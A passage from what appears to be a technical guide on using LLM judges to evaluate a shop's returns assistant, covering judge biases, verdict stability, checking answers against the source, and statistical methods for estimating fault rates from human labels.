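|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, source has the answer | 96.0% | 92.0% | 64.0% | 93.6% |
| Refusal, source lacks the answer | 48.4% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
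| Faithfulness, question answering | 84.4% | 72.0% | 68.0% | 83.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 50.4% | 50.8% | 70.4% |
| Completeness, question answering | 48.4% | 41.2% | 39.6% | – |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 60.6% | 56.2% | – |
| Conciseness, question answering | 15.3% | 20.4% | 12.9% | – |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 26.2% | 22.5% | – |
| Average | 55.3% | 51.9% | 45.8% | – |

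OpenAI's o1 had the best average of the 20 models tested, at 55.3%. It was good at picking the more faithful of two answers to a question but much weaker on summaries, whose sources were about four times as long.

The second row is the most worrying for the returns assistant. It covers pairs where one answer was a correct refusal and the other contained made-up information. o1 preferred the refusal in both orders for less than half of them. If a customer asks whether the box contains a return label, a judge like this could easily prefer an invented "yes" to "the policy doesn't say".

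On conciseness in question answering, o1 scored below chance, so it wasn't just guessing. The worse answers averaged 281 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 116 for the better ones. In many of the worse answers, a model had inserted quotations from the source. That extra text was supported, so the result shows a preference for more material, not for invented detail. But the same preference would also favor answer B's additions.

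MiniCheck beat o1 by 11 points on summaries and nearly matched it on questions, although it checked each answer separately. This is good evidence that checking each answer against the source works at least as well as comparing the answers, even when the goal is to pick the more faithful one. MiniCheck did badly when the right choice was a refusal, perhaps because a source seldom contains a statement of what it leaves out.

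Some verdicts were correct for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether six models' explanations of their correct verdicts relied on the intended criterion. When a verdict counted as correct only if its explanation did so, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Verdicts on refusal and faithfulness mostly relied on the right criterion, while those on completeness and conciseness often did not. Giving the judge only the relevant criterion helped slightly, so having to apply the criteria in sequence was only part of the difficulty.

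These models date from early 2025 or before, and the best current ones are probably much better at such comparisons. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, partly on JudgeBench, whose 350 items are labeled for objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the labels 66.7% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But solving a math problem is a different skill from checking a text against a policy, so ContextualJudgeBench scores may not have risen as much.

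Newer results on ContextualJudgeBench cover less capable models. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested open-weight models and reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict. Most did only slightly better than chance. Many preferred shorter answers, unlike o1, but they often favored an attempted answer over a justified refusal. Training on example pairs improved results in most categories. A team can't assume its judge favors long answers and correct for that, because it may favor short ones.

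### Detail, confidence, length and position

Several features of Answer B could win it a comparison, whatever the policy contains. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines concreteness bias as a preference for answers with specific details, such as numbers and complex terms, and assertiveness bias as a preference for confident statements over hedged ones. A judge with concreteness bias would favor the 95% approval rate, and one with assertiveness bias would favor "within 10 days" because it omits the policy's "usually". *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases automatically, found that the small model Mistral-7B preferred more comprehensive answers even when the additional information was unnecessary.

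In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether features like these affect comparisons more than separate scores. They took pairs of answers from the benchmark MT-Bench and recorded which answer each of four judges preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a different style, with instructions not to change its factual content, including any errors. The table shows how often this reversed the judge's preference.

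| Change to the losing answer | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction in the request and the judges had to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Judges that scored each answer separately gave equal scores in 85–93% of pairs, but judges that compared the answers called a tie in only 2–7%, even though the prompt offered that option.

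The separate scores are probably stable partly because they are coarse. If a judge gives nearly every decent answer the same score, a change of tone won't alter the result, but neither will a small improvement, as Landesberg found. Whether to score answers separately or compare them depends on whether a team is more worried about missing a small gain or about rewarding style. For unsupported detail, a team can avoid this trade-off by having the judge check each claim against the source, which requires no scale.

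Tripathi and colleagues tested only Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and none of the tests concerned faithfulness. The figure for assertive answers still matters to the shop, because a more confident answer can leave out a hedge such as "usually".

The order of the answers also affects verdicts. In Anand's pairwise test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. A new version no better than the old one would therefore win about 54% of comparisons if the software always showed its answer first. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as how far the win rate for answers in a given position was from 50%. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't expose this bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the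 same verdicts on every repeat but had the two highest position biases.

The standard remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if both verdicts agree, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends calling a tie or asking a person when they disagree. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), swapping the order changed the verdict on 21.9% of items for a judge that writes out its verdicts, and on 0.2% for a reward model that scores answers one at a time. Swapping doesn't help with the other biases, because an answer with an invented figure contains it in either position.

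The difference in length between two answers may now have little effect on a judge's verdict. Studies from 2023 found large effects, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation, with a coefficient below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Their test used ordinary answers and a single prompt, so it doesn't show how judges respond to invented details.

### How stable a verdict is

A verdict can also change when a team runs the same comparison again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each with GPT-4o-mini and again with GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. The rate was above 20% for eight pairs with each judge and reached 56% for one pair, where neither answer won half the runs.

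Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the changes probably reflect position bias. The pairs were also deliberately difficult because both answers were good. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges usually picked a winner when they saw the answers together. A forced choice can make a negligible difference look like a clear result. The separate scores were also noisy, each with a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

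Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output least random, cut the rate of changed verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the normal temperature, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Both models are small, older, and from the same company. Answers that differed more from each other would give steadier verdicts.

Repeating a comparison makes the verdict more stable but not necessarily more accurate. When Xu and colleagues had judges vote on each pair ten times, accuracy barely changed. In a win rate over 1,000 pairs, random flips in the verdicts largely cancel out, though they pull the result toward 50%. If each verdict had a 13.6% chance of flipping, a true win rate of 58% would appear as 0.58 × 0.864 + 0.42 × 0.136 = 55.8%. Adding more pairs doesn't cancel out a bias toward invented detail.

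### Ranking versions and clearing answers

Despite these biases, comparisons can rank models well. Remeli and Hardt took five benchmarks whose questions have known answers and ranked between 10 and 27 models on each, using a judge that did not see the correct answers. They compared each ranking with one based on the models' real accuracy. With the small model gpt-oss-20b as judge, only 6–9% of model pairs were in a different order in the two rankings on four of the benchmarks.

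The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, was a harder test because the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of the questions correctly. Ranking models by its comparisons of two answers put 20% of the pairs of models in the wrong order, versus 38.2% when it marked each answer as correct or incorrect without seeing the right one. A weak judge can apparently recognize the better of two answers more easily than it can tell whether one answer is true. With the much stronger o3 as judge, the two methods did about equally well. Correcting for style and for the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the rankings.

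This is a good reply to the objection that comparisons reward only style, and it offers some reassurance to a team choosing between two very different models. But a ranking averages thousands of verdicts, so it can't show whether the one answer a customer receives contains invented details. A version that invents details in 7% of its answers may deserve first place if its rivals do so in 15%, but 70 of every 1,000 customers will still get an invented detail. About 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons were between two correct answers or two incorrect ones, and the judge had to name a winner even when both were incorrect.

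The result also applies only to tasks with a known correct answer. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether comparisons track correctness in open-ended writing, which is closer to what the returns assistant does. Except in a check on one benchmark, they excluded pairs of models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Two versions of the same assistant may also differ very little. Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers and found that 70% were too small for their benchmarks to detect reliably.

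### Assessing each answer before comparing

Judges often notice a fault and then pick the faulty answer anyway. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the worse answer's weakness. In one example, the user wanted a witty headline about a study that linked spinach to intelligence. The judge noted that one headline was slightly sensationalized but chose it because it was more engaging, whereas people had preferred the other.

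Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each answer in a separate request, without seeing the other. The judge then receives both assessments and compares the answers. The researchers tested this on 319 misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instructions, and on 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows accuracy for two of the judges.

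| Judge and pairs | Separate scores | Direct comparison | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, misleading pairs | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, misleading pairs | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary pairs | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary pairs | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Scoring answers separately was more accurate than comparing them on misleading pairs, but less accurate on ordinary ones. PREPAIR, which has the judge assess each answer separately before comparing them, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs to that of separate scoring but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs by three points. GPT-4o gained almost nothing, so stronger judges may benefit less from this method. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the same kind of assessments while seeing both answers, it scored only 68.7% on the misleading pairs, which suggests that most of the benefit comes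 from assessing each answer separately.

Answer B is misleading in this sense because it looks better but breaks the rule about keeping to the policy. PREPAIR would probably help a weaker judge reject it. But the method still ends in a choice between two answers, so the team doesn't learn whether the winner is fit to send.

Pairs can also help train a judge that later works on single answers. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, took labeled answers and had a model write a matching answer for each that deserved the opposite label. For the returns assistant, such a pair might differ only in the word "usually". They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on both the single answers and the pairs, then tested it on single answers. On a hallucination test, it scored 99.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines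 precision and recall. The same model trained only on single answers scored 94.9, while GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 87.5 and 91.0 without special training. The comparison with the larger models favors the trained judge because its training examples came from the same collection as the test.

### Checking first, then comparing

A team can get the benefits of both methods by checking every answer against the source and comparing only the answers that pass. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 test questions through the old and new versions of its assistant. In a direct comparison, the new version wins 580 of the 1,000 pairs, or 58%. The claim-level check finds unsupported detail in 4% of the old version's answers and 7% of the new version's. If failures in the two versions are independent, the expected numbers are:

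- both pass: 1,000 × 0.96 × 0.93 ≈ 893
- only the old version passes: 1,000 × 0.96 × 0.07 ≈ 67
- only the new version passes: 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.93 ≈ 37
- neither passes: 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.07 ≈ 3

| Result of the check | Pairs | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 893 | A comparison can now show which version is more helpful |
| Only the old version passes | 67 | The new version added a fault to an answer that was sound |
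| Only the new version passes | 37 | The new version avoided a fault that the old one had |
| Neither passes | 3 | There is no acceptable answer, so neither version should get a win |

The win rate of 58% combines all four rows. Suppose the new version's 580 wins consist of 500 in the first row, 60 in the second, 18 in the third and 2 in the fourth. Among pairs with two faithful answers, it wins 500 of 893, or 56%, so it does seem somewhat more helpful. But in 60 pairs, its unsupported answer beats a supported one. For a product that puts faithfulness first, those wins are errors, yet they raise the overall win rate.

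The team could correct the win rate by counting each pair with only one passing answer as a win for the version that passed. The new version would have 537 wins (500 + 37) and the old one 460 (393 + 67). The new version would still be ahead, although 70 of its answers contained unsupported detail, compared with 40 of the old version's. Because even the corrected win rate doesn't show this increase, the team should report the failure rates separately and decide how high a rate it will accept before it sees the results. With a limit of 5%, the old version would pass and the new one would fail, whatever the win rate.

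The rise from 4% to 7% could partly be chance. Only the pairs in which one version passes and the other fails affect the difference, and for these the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(67 + 37 − 30² / 1,000) ≈ 20

The new version therefore has 30 more failures, give or take 20, a rise of one to five percentage points. The team can be fairly confident that faithfulness got worse, but not that it got much worse. A test with 200 questions would probably have been too small to show the decline.

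In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, because questions that the policy doesn't cover will tend to make both versions add unsupported detail. At the extreme, the new version would fail on all 40 questions that the old one failed on, plus 30 more. Both would then pass on 930 questions, only the old version on 30, only the new version on none, and neither on 40. The failure rates and the win rate could be the same as if the failures were independent, but the team would have a different problem to fix. It should therefore count the four groups from the results, not calculate them from the two failure rates.

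When both answers in a pair pass the check, the judge should see the customer's message and the policy and decide only which answer is clearer and more useful. The software should run each comparison in both orders and allow ties. This takes 2,000 checks and 1,786 comparisons, nearly twice as many requests as comparing every pair in both orders without a check. The check will miss some faults, and an answer with a missed one can still win the comparison.

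The 67 pairs in which only the old version passes are the most useful to read. If most of the new answers in those pairs include an unsupported promise of a return label, for example, the cause may be an instruction to anticipate the customer's next question. The team can reword that instruction and run all 1,000 questions again, since a fix for one invented detail can easily introduce another.

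## Measuring the judge against human labels

The shop's comparison of its two versions assumed the judge's findings were correct. But a judge misses some unsupported detail and flags some sound answers, so when it flags 4% of answers, the true share with unsupported detail may be higher or lower. People have to label some of the same answers to measure how often the judge makes each mistake.

### Drawing and labeling a sample

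The shop should draw answers at random from real traffic, each with the customer's message and the policy text the generator received. Human labels for faithfulness are often inconsistent, and careless ones can make a good judge look bad, so two people should label every claim by the rubric without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. Where they disagree, a third person who knows the policy well decides. If the rubric allows both readings, the shop should rewrite the rule and relabel any earlier answers it affects.

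*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes two further checks on human labelers. Three trained raters at Amazon Web Services scored each of 5,364 answers. The researchers slipped in altered answers that deserved low scores and removed raters who repeatedly missed them. A more experienced team also scored 210 of the answers, and the raters matched its scores 91% of the time on average.

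Labelers should also write down why they rejected a claim. Netflix has its raters do this for the one-sentence explanations that accompany its recommendations, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026). Another model then checks whether the judge rejected an explanation for the right reason. Without this check, a judge that objected to the correct 30-day limit in an answer could still be marked right because the answer also included an invented return label.

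The shop should divide the labeled answers at random into a tuning set and a held-out set. Engineers can read the tuning set while they improve the judge's prompt, but should use the held-out set only to measure the final version. Trying many prompts on the same answers and keeping the best makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true recall of 80%, with independent errors. On 30 faulty answers, the best of the 20 will catch about 92% on average, just by luck. If the team changes the prompt again after seeing the held-out results, it needs to label new answers for the next measurement.

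### Rare faults and raw agreement

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 3% are faulty. The judge finds 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 8% of the rest.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Sound answers | 776 | 8,924 | 9,700 |
| All answers | 1,046 | 8,954 | 10,000 |

The judge's precision is 270 / 1,046, or 26%, so about three of every four flags are false alarms. The judge is right at least nine times in ten on both sound and faulty answers, but there are 32 times as many sound answers, so the 8% of them it wrongly flags outnumber the faulty answers it catches.

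The judge agrees with the human labels on 9,194 of the 10,000 answers, or 92%. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on 97% but find no faults. In its October 2026 guidance for auditing judges, Google warns that when most of a test set is sound, a lenient judge can look accurate while missing the errors. It therefore recommends chance-corrected measures of agreement with experts (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

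Cohen's kappa does reveal a judge that never flags anything, because that judge scores 0. The judge in the table scores 0.37, well below the minimum of 0.61 that Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends. But kappa also depends on the proportion of answers in the test set that are faulty. If half were faulty, a judge with the same recall and false-alarm rate would score 0.82. A team could therefore approve or reject the same judge depending on the proportion of faulty answers in its test set.

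In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, all three human raters agreed 81% of the time, but the average chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28 because most answers got similar scores. It is safer to report the judge's recall and false-alarm rate separately, each with the number of labels used to calculate it, than to report agreement alone.

### Recovering the true rate from the flagged rate

The judge in the example flags 10.46% of answers, about three and a half times the true rate of 3%. The flags come from two groups:

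flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for the true rate in 1978, to correct the results of medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for LLM judges:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With the example's figures, the formula gives (0.1046 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.0246 / 0.82 = 0.03, the 3% the example started with. The numerator is the share of answers the judge flagged minus the share it would flag if every answer were sound. The formula corrects only the total, so it doesn't separate the 270 real faults from the 776 false alarms.

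### What 300 random labels can measure

The shop has to estimate the judge's recall and false-alarm rate from its labels. A random sample of 300 answers will contain about nine faulty ones, though it could easily contain five or fourteen. If the judge flags eight of the nine, its measured recall is 89%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 98%, so the shop can't tell whether the judge misses almost nothing or two faults in five.

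FORSMILE reports that people at Netflix regrade about 300 outputs a week to check that the judge hasn't drifted. Measuring a recall of 90% to within six points takes about 100 faulty outputs. If 3% of outputs are faulty, random samples of 300 a week would take about 11 weeks to yield that many, and the generator may well have changed by then.

The sample gives a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, because about 291 of its answers are sound. If the judge flags 23 of them, the interval for that rate is about 5% to 12%. Even this interval is too wide for the correction formula, as the table shows.

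| Recall | False-alarm rate | Corrected rate of faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 3.0% |
| 57% | 8% | 5.0% |
| 98% | 8% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 12% | −2.0%, so the team would report zero |

When faults are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate distorts the corrected rate more than a large error in recall. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. In terms of faults, it is

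variance = [f(1 − f)/n + π²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − π)²a(1 − a)/m₂] / (r − a)²

Here π is the true rate, f is the flagged rate among the n answers the judge reads, r is the recall measured on m₁ faulty answers, and a is the false-alarm rate measured on m₂ sound ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With 10,000 judged answers and 300 labels, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.000009, 0.000009 and 0.000238. The margin is 3.8 percentage points, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate.

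Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, their intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never did.

If the shop only wants the share of faulty answers, it could ignore the judge and count the nine faulty answers in its labeled sample. That gives 3% with a margin of 1.9 points, half the margin of the corrected estimate from the same labels. Under Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge equally accurate on faulty and sound answers must be right about 97% of the time for the correction to beat simple counting when 3% of answers are faulty. When half are faulty, about 85% is enough. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier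 benchmark.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction formula with prediction-powered inference, which uses the labels to measure how far the judge's total is off. Suppose the judge flags 31 of the 300 labeled answers and people find nine faulty. The judge has overstated the rate by 10.3 − 3.0 = 7.3 points, and subtracting this from the 10.46% it flagged overall leaves 3.1%. A tuned version gives the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1:

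estimated rate = faulty share of sample + weight × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in sample)

A weight of 0 means relying on people alone. In this example, the best weight is about 0.25. The margins in the table are only approximate because they come from large-sample formulas, and the shop's data includes just nine faulty answers.

| Method, using 300 random labels | Margin of error around 3% |
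|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.7 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula in large samples. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, measures the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval. Here 300 labels have an effective sample size of about 376. The gain is small because so many of the judge's flags are wrong. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 1%, the effective sample size would be about 820.

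Prediction-powered inference requires the labeled answers to resemble the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of faulty answers in the labeled set differs from that in the traffic. They also show that the correction formula remains unbiased in this case, provided the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both.

### Labeling more of the flagged answers

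A team can find more faulty answers with the same amount of labeling if it labels a larger share of the answers the judge flagged. Suppose the shop labels 150 of the 1,046 flagged answers and 150 of the 8,954 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. It will find about 39 faulty answers in the flagged group, over four times as many as in the whole random sample. The shop can then estimate the judge's precision to within about seven percentage points.

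But the sample no longer resembles the traffic, so the shop has to weight each label by the number of answers it represents, which is about 7 for a flagged answer and 60 for an unflagged one. If the unflagged group yields one faulty answer, an unweighted count gives a recall of 39 out of 40, or 98%. The weighted recall is 270 / (270 + 60), or 82%. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses weights this way to correct its hallucination rates after oversampling rare categories.

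With correct weights, the margin of error for the share of faulty answers falls to roughly 1.1 points. Recall remains hard to measure because it depends on the faults the judge missed, and only 30 of the 8,954 unflagged answers contain one. The 150 labeled answers from this group have a 60% chance of including none of those faults, which would make the estimated recall 100%. Even then, up to about 2% of unflagged answers could be faulty, which would mean 179 missed faults and a recall as low as 60%. Labeling 1,000 unflagged answers would find about three misses and narrow the interval for recall to roughly 77–98%.

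*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of this difficulty. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their intervals for recall stayed wide.

The shop can divide the unflagged answers further. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups outputs by reported confidence and points out that even badly calibrated confidence can help if it separates groups with different error rates. The estimates remain valid because people label a random sample from every group and weight the results. The shop could separate out answers to questions its policy doesn't cover, where invented details are more likely, and label more of those.

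### Planting errors

A team can also make its own faulty answers by adding an unsupported detail to sound ones. With 200 planted faults, it can measure the judge's recall to within about four percentage points if recall is around 90%, and it can test each label in the rubric separately. But the result applies only to faults like the planted ones. An engineer asked to invent details may often add a made-up figure such as "95% of returns" but seldom think to overstate a claim by dropping a "usually".

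High recall on planted faults can also be misleading. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents handling cases such as refunds. One judge saw only the agent's final reply, but 200 of the planted faults affected earlier steps and left the reply unchanged. The judge couldn't have detected these faults, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on which of four types they were. It was flagging replies it would have flagged anyway, including 13 of the 17 replies from fault-free runs that ended in full-price refunds. When the same model could see the steps, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs.

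The remedy is to run the judge on each answer with and without the planted fault:

detection = flagged share with the fault − flagged share without it

If the judge flags 180 of the 200 altered answers and 16 of the originals, detection is 90% − 8% = 82 points.

Faults can be more natural if the generator writes them itself. The shop could give the generator a policy with a sentence about a return label, and remove that sentence from the judge's copy. Any answer that promises a label would then contain a claim that the judge's copy doesn't support. The method needs testing, and it may still miss the kinds of detail a generator invents when it has no source.

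### When the generator improves

A judge's recall can differ greatly between generators. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, studied models that turn knowledge graphs into text. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a player, "club" and a team. The text should state those facts and add nothing.

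Two models, the older T5-Large and the much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra, wrote texts from the same 110 graphs. One researcher labeled the texts, and a second settled disputed cases. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, checked the same texts against the graphs.

| Judge and generator | Human-marked failures found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, T5-Large | 11 of 14 | 11 of 21 |
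| GLM, T5-Large | 11 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| DeepSeek, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| GLM, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 of 9 | 0 of 2 |

T5-Large often garbled names or reversed relations, and DeepSeek caught every failure of this kind. All nine of Nemotron's failures were plausible details that the graph did not support. Across both generators, the judges flagged only one of 12 such details, although one of their questions was specifically about unsupported facts. DeepSeek still agreed with the human labels on 97 of Nemotron's 110 texts (88%), so raw agreement again reveals little about how well a judge catches unsupported detail.

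The counts are small, but the 95% intervals for DeepSeek's recall, 52–92% on T5-Large and 2–44% on Nemotron, do not overlap. Priyanka and colleagues ran both judges with reasoning turned off, and stronger judges may do better. But the second researcher could see the judges' explanations while settling disputes, which may have favored the judges. The recall figures also leave out errors that both the people and the judges missed, so the true recall may be lower.

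If the judge's error rates change between versions of a product, a worse version can appear better. Suppose 4% of the old returns assistant's answers are faulty, and 7% of the new assistant's are. The judge wrongly flags 8% of the sound answers from each version, but it catches 90% of the old version's faulty answers and only 30% of the new version's, because the new version's invented details are subtler. It therefore flags 11.3% of the old answers and 9.5% of the new ones. Applying the correction formula to both versions with the error rates measured on the old one gives estimated fault rates of 4.0% for the old version and 1.9% for the new one, so the new version appears to have about half as many faults.

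Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an equally misleading result in real data. Two judges marked the answers that two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam questions. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates based on the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
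|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting for judge errors with the same error rates for both models made the estimated difference between them worse than no correction, and the whole confidence interval was on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this but gave an interval too wide to use. Tuned prediction-powered inference put the correct model ahead but overestimated its lead.

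Fiedler recommends first checking the judge on each model using Youden's J. J is the judge's recall on faults minus its false-alarm rate, which is also the denominator of the correction formula. A judge with a J near zero hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, which was a clear warning. The values were closer on mathematics questions, but using shared error rates still gave Qwen a false lead. The shop should therefore label answers from both versions before comparing their corrected rates.

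### Judges that check their own model

Many teams use the same model as generator and judge, so the judge may rate its own answers too highly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found some evidence of this in older models. When their study used human scores to control for quality, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers, and those of related models, higher than other answers. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower. The ratings were mostly of qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, which are more subjective than whether a source supports an answer.

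Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested source checking directly. They changed one fact in the passages supporting each question, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed. The main analysis covers 275 questions.

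Because all three judges read every answer, Selvam and Ghosh could compare them on the same text:

same-model effect = own model's verdict − average verdict of the other two judges

When answers repeated the planted error, judging its own model's answers changed a judge's flag rate by an average of −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). The judges were about as good at catching these errors in their own model's answers as in the others'. Gemini caught errors in its own answers six percentage points more often than the other judges did, but it was also the strictest judge of GPT's and Grok's answers.

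The judges, which had to report any error, also flagged some answers that had avoided the planted one. The automatic labels counted these flags as false alarms because they recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted error. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 of these flags. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error. For example, one answer attributed a lease-accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the source attributed it to another body. Of the other three flags, two were labeling mistakes and one was unclear.

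Own-model judges flagged answers without the planted error 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this gap to a mismatch between the labels and the judges' task, not to leniency. But if most of the flags on these answers were right, own-model judges may be missing real errors. The study also planted contradictions, which the judges of the knowledge-graph texts caught far more often than unsupported additions. The shop can reuse its generator as the judge if labels show that it performs well, but this study doesn't rule out self-preference for invented details.

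Reviewing false alarms can also reveal faults that the labelers overlooked. If 5% of the 776 false alarms in the shop's example were such faults, precision would rise from 26% to 30%, and the true rate from 3% to 3.4%. A person should therefore recheck answers on which the judge and the labelers disagree. Rechecking only those would favor the judge, because it would never uncover faults that both had missed, so the person should also recheck a random sample of answers that both had passed. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 31 such answers and found no missed errors.

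### Agreement between judges

Google's guidance also recommends checking whether a judge's scores are stable across repeated runs, Lagonsin reports, because large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. It also recommends having separate judges each assess one criterion, to reduce the influence of polished writing on other scores. Finally, it suggests running at least two different models on the same output and comparing their verdicts, which can reveal a decline in judging quality without immediate human review.

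Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears. Two judges that each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but if they miss the same faults, the second judge catches no additional ones. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. The knowledge-graph study supports this advice, since DeepSeek and GLM both passed eight of Nemotron's nine failures despite coming from different companies.

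A small set of human labels can be more useful than many extra judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes tests at the National University of Singapore in which 14 judges accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but also accepted too many invalid ones. Researchers used five human-labeled datasets to model and correct the judges' biases. This reduced the largest error in their estimates to 1.2%, about half that of the best method for combining all 14 judges.

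A second judge can still help the shop decide which answers people should label. Answers on which the two judges disagree probably include some faults the first judge missed, so the shop can label a larger share of them. It also needs to label a random sample of the answers both judges passed, because these may contain additions that neither judge notices. It then needs to weight the labels to correct for the different sampling rates.

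## Running the check and acting on its flags

Once the team has measured its judge's errors, it can run the judge on a fixed test set before each release and on live traffic afterwards. In a common arrangement, cheap software screens the live answers first, a more expensive judge reads the remaining ones, and people handle disputed or serious cases.

### Before and after a release

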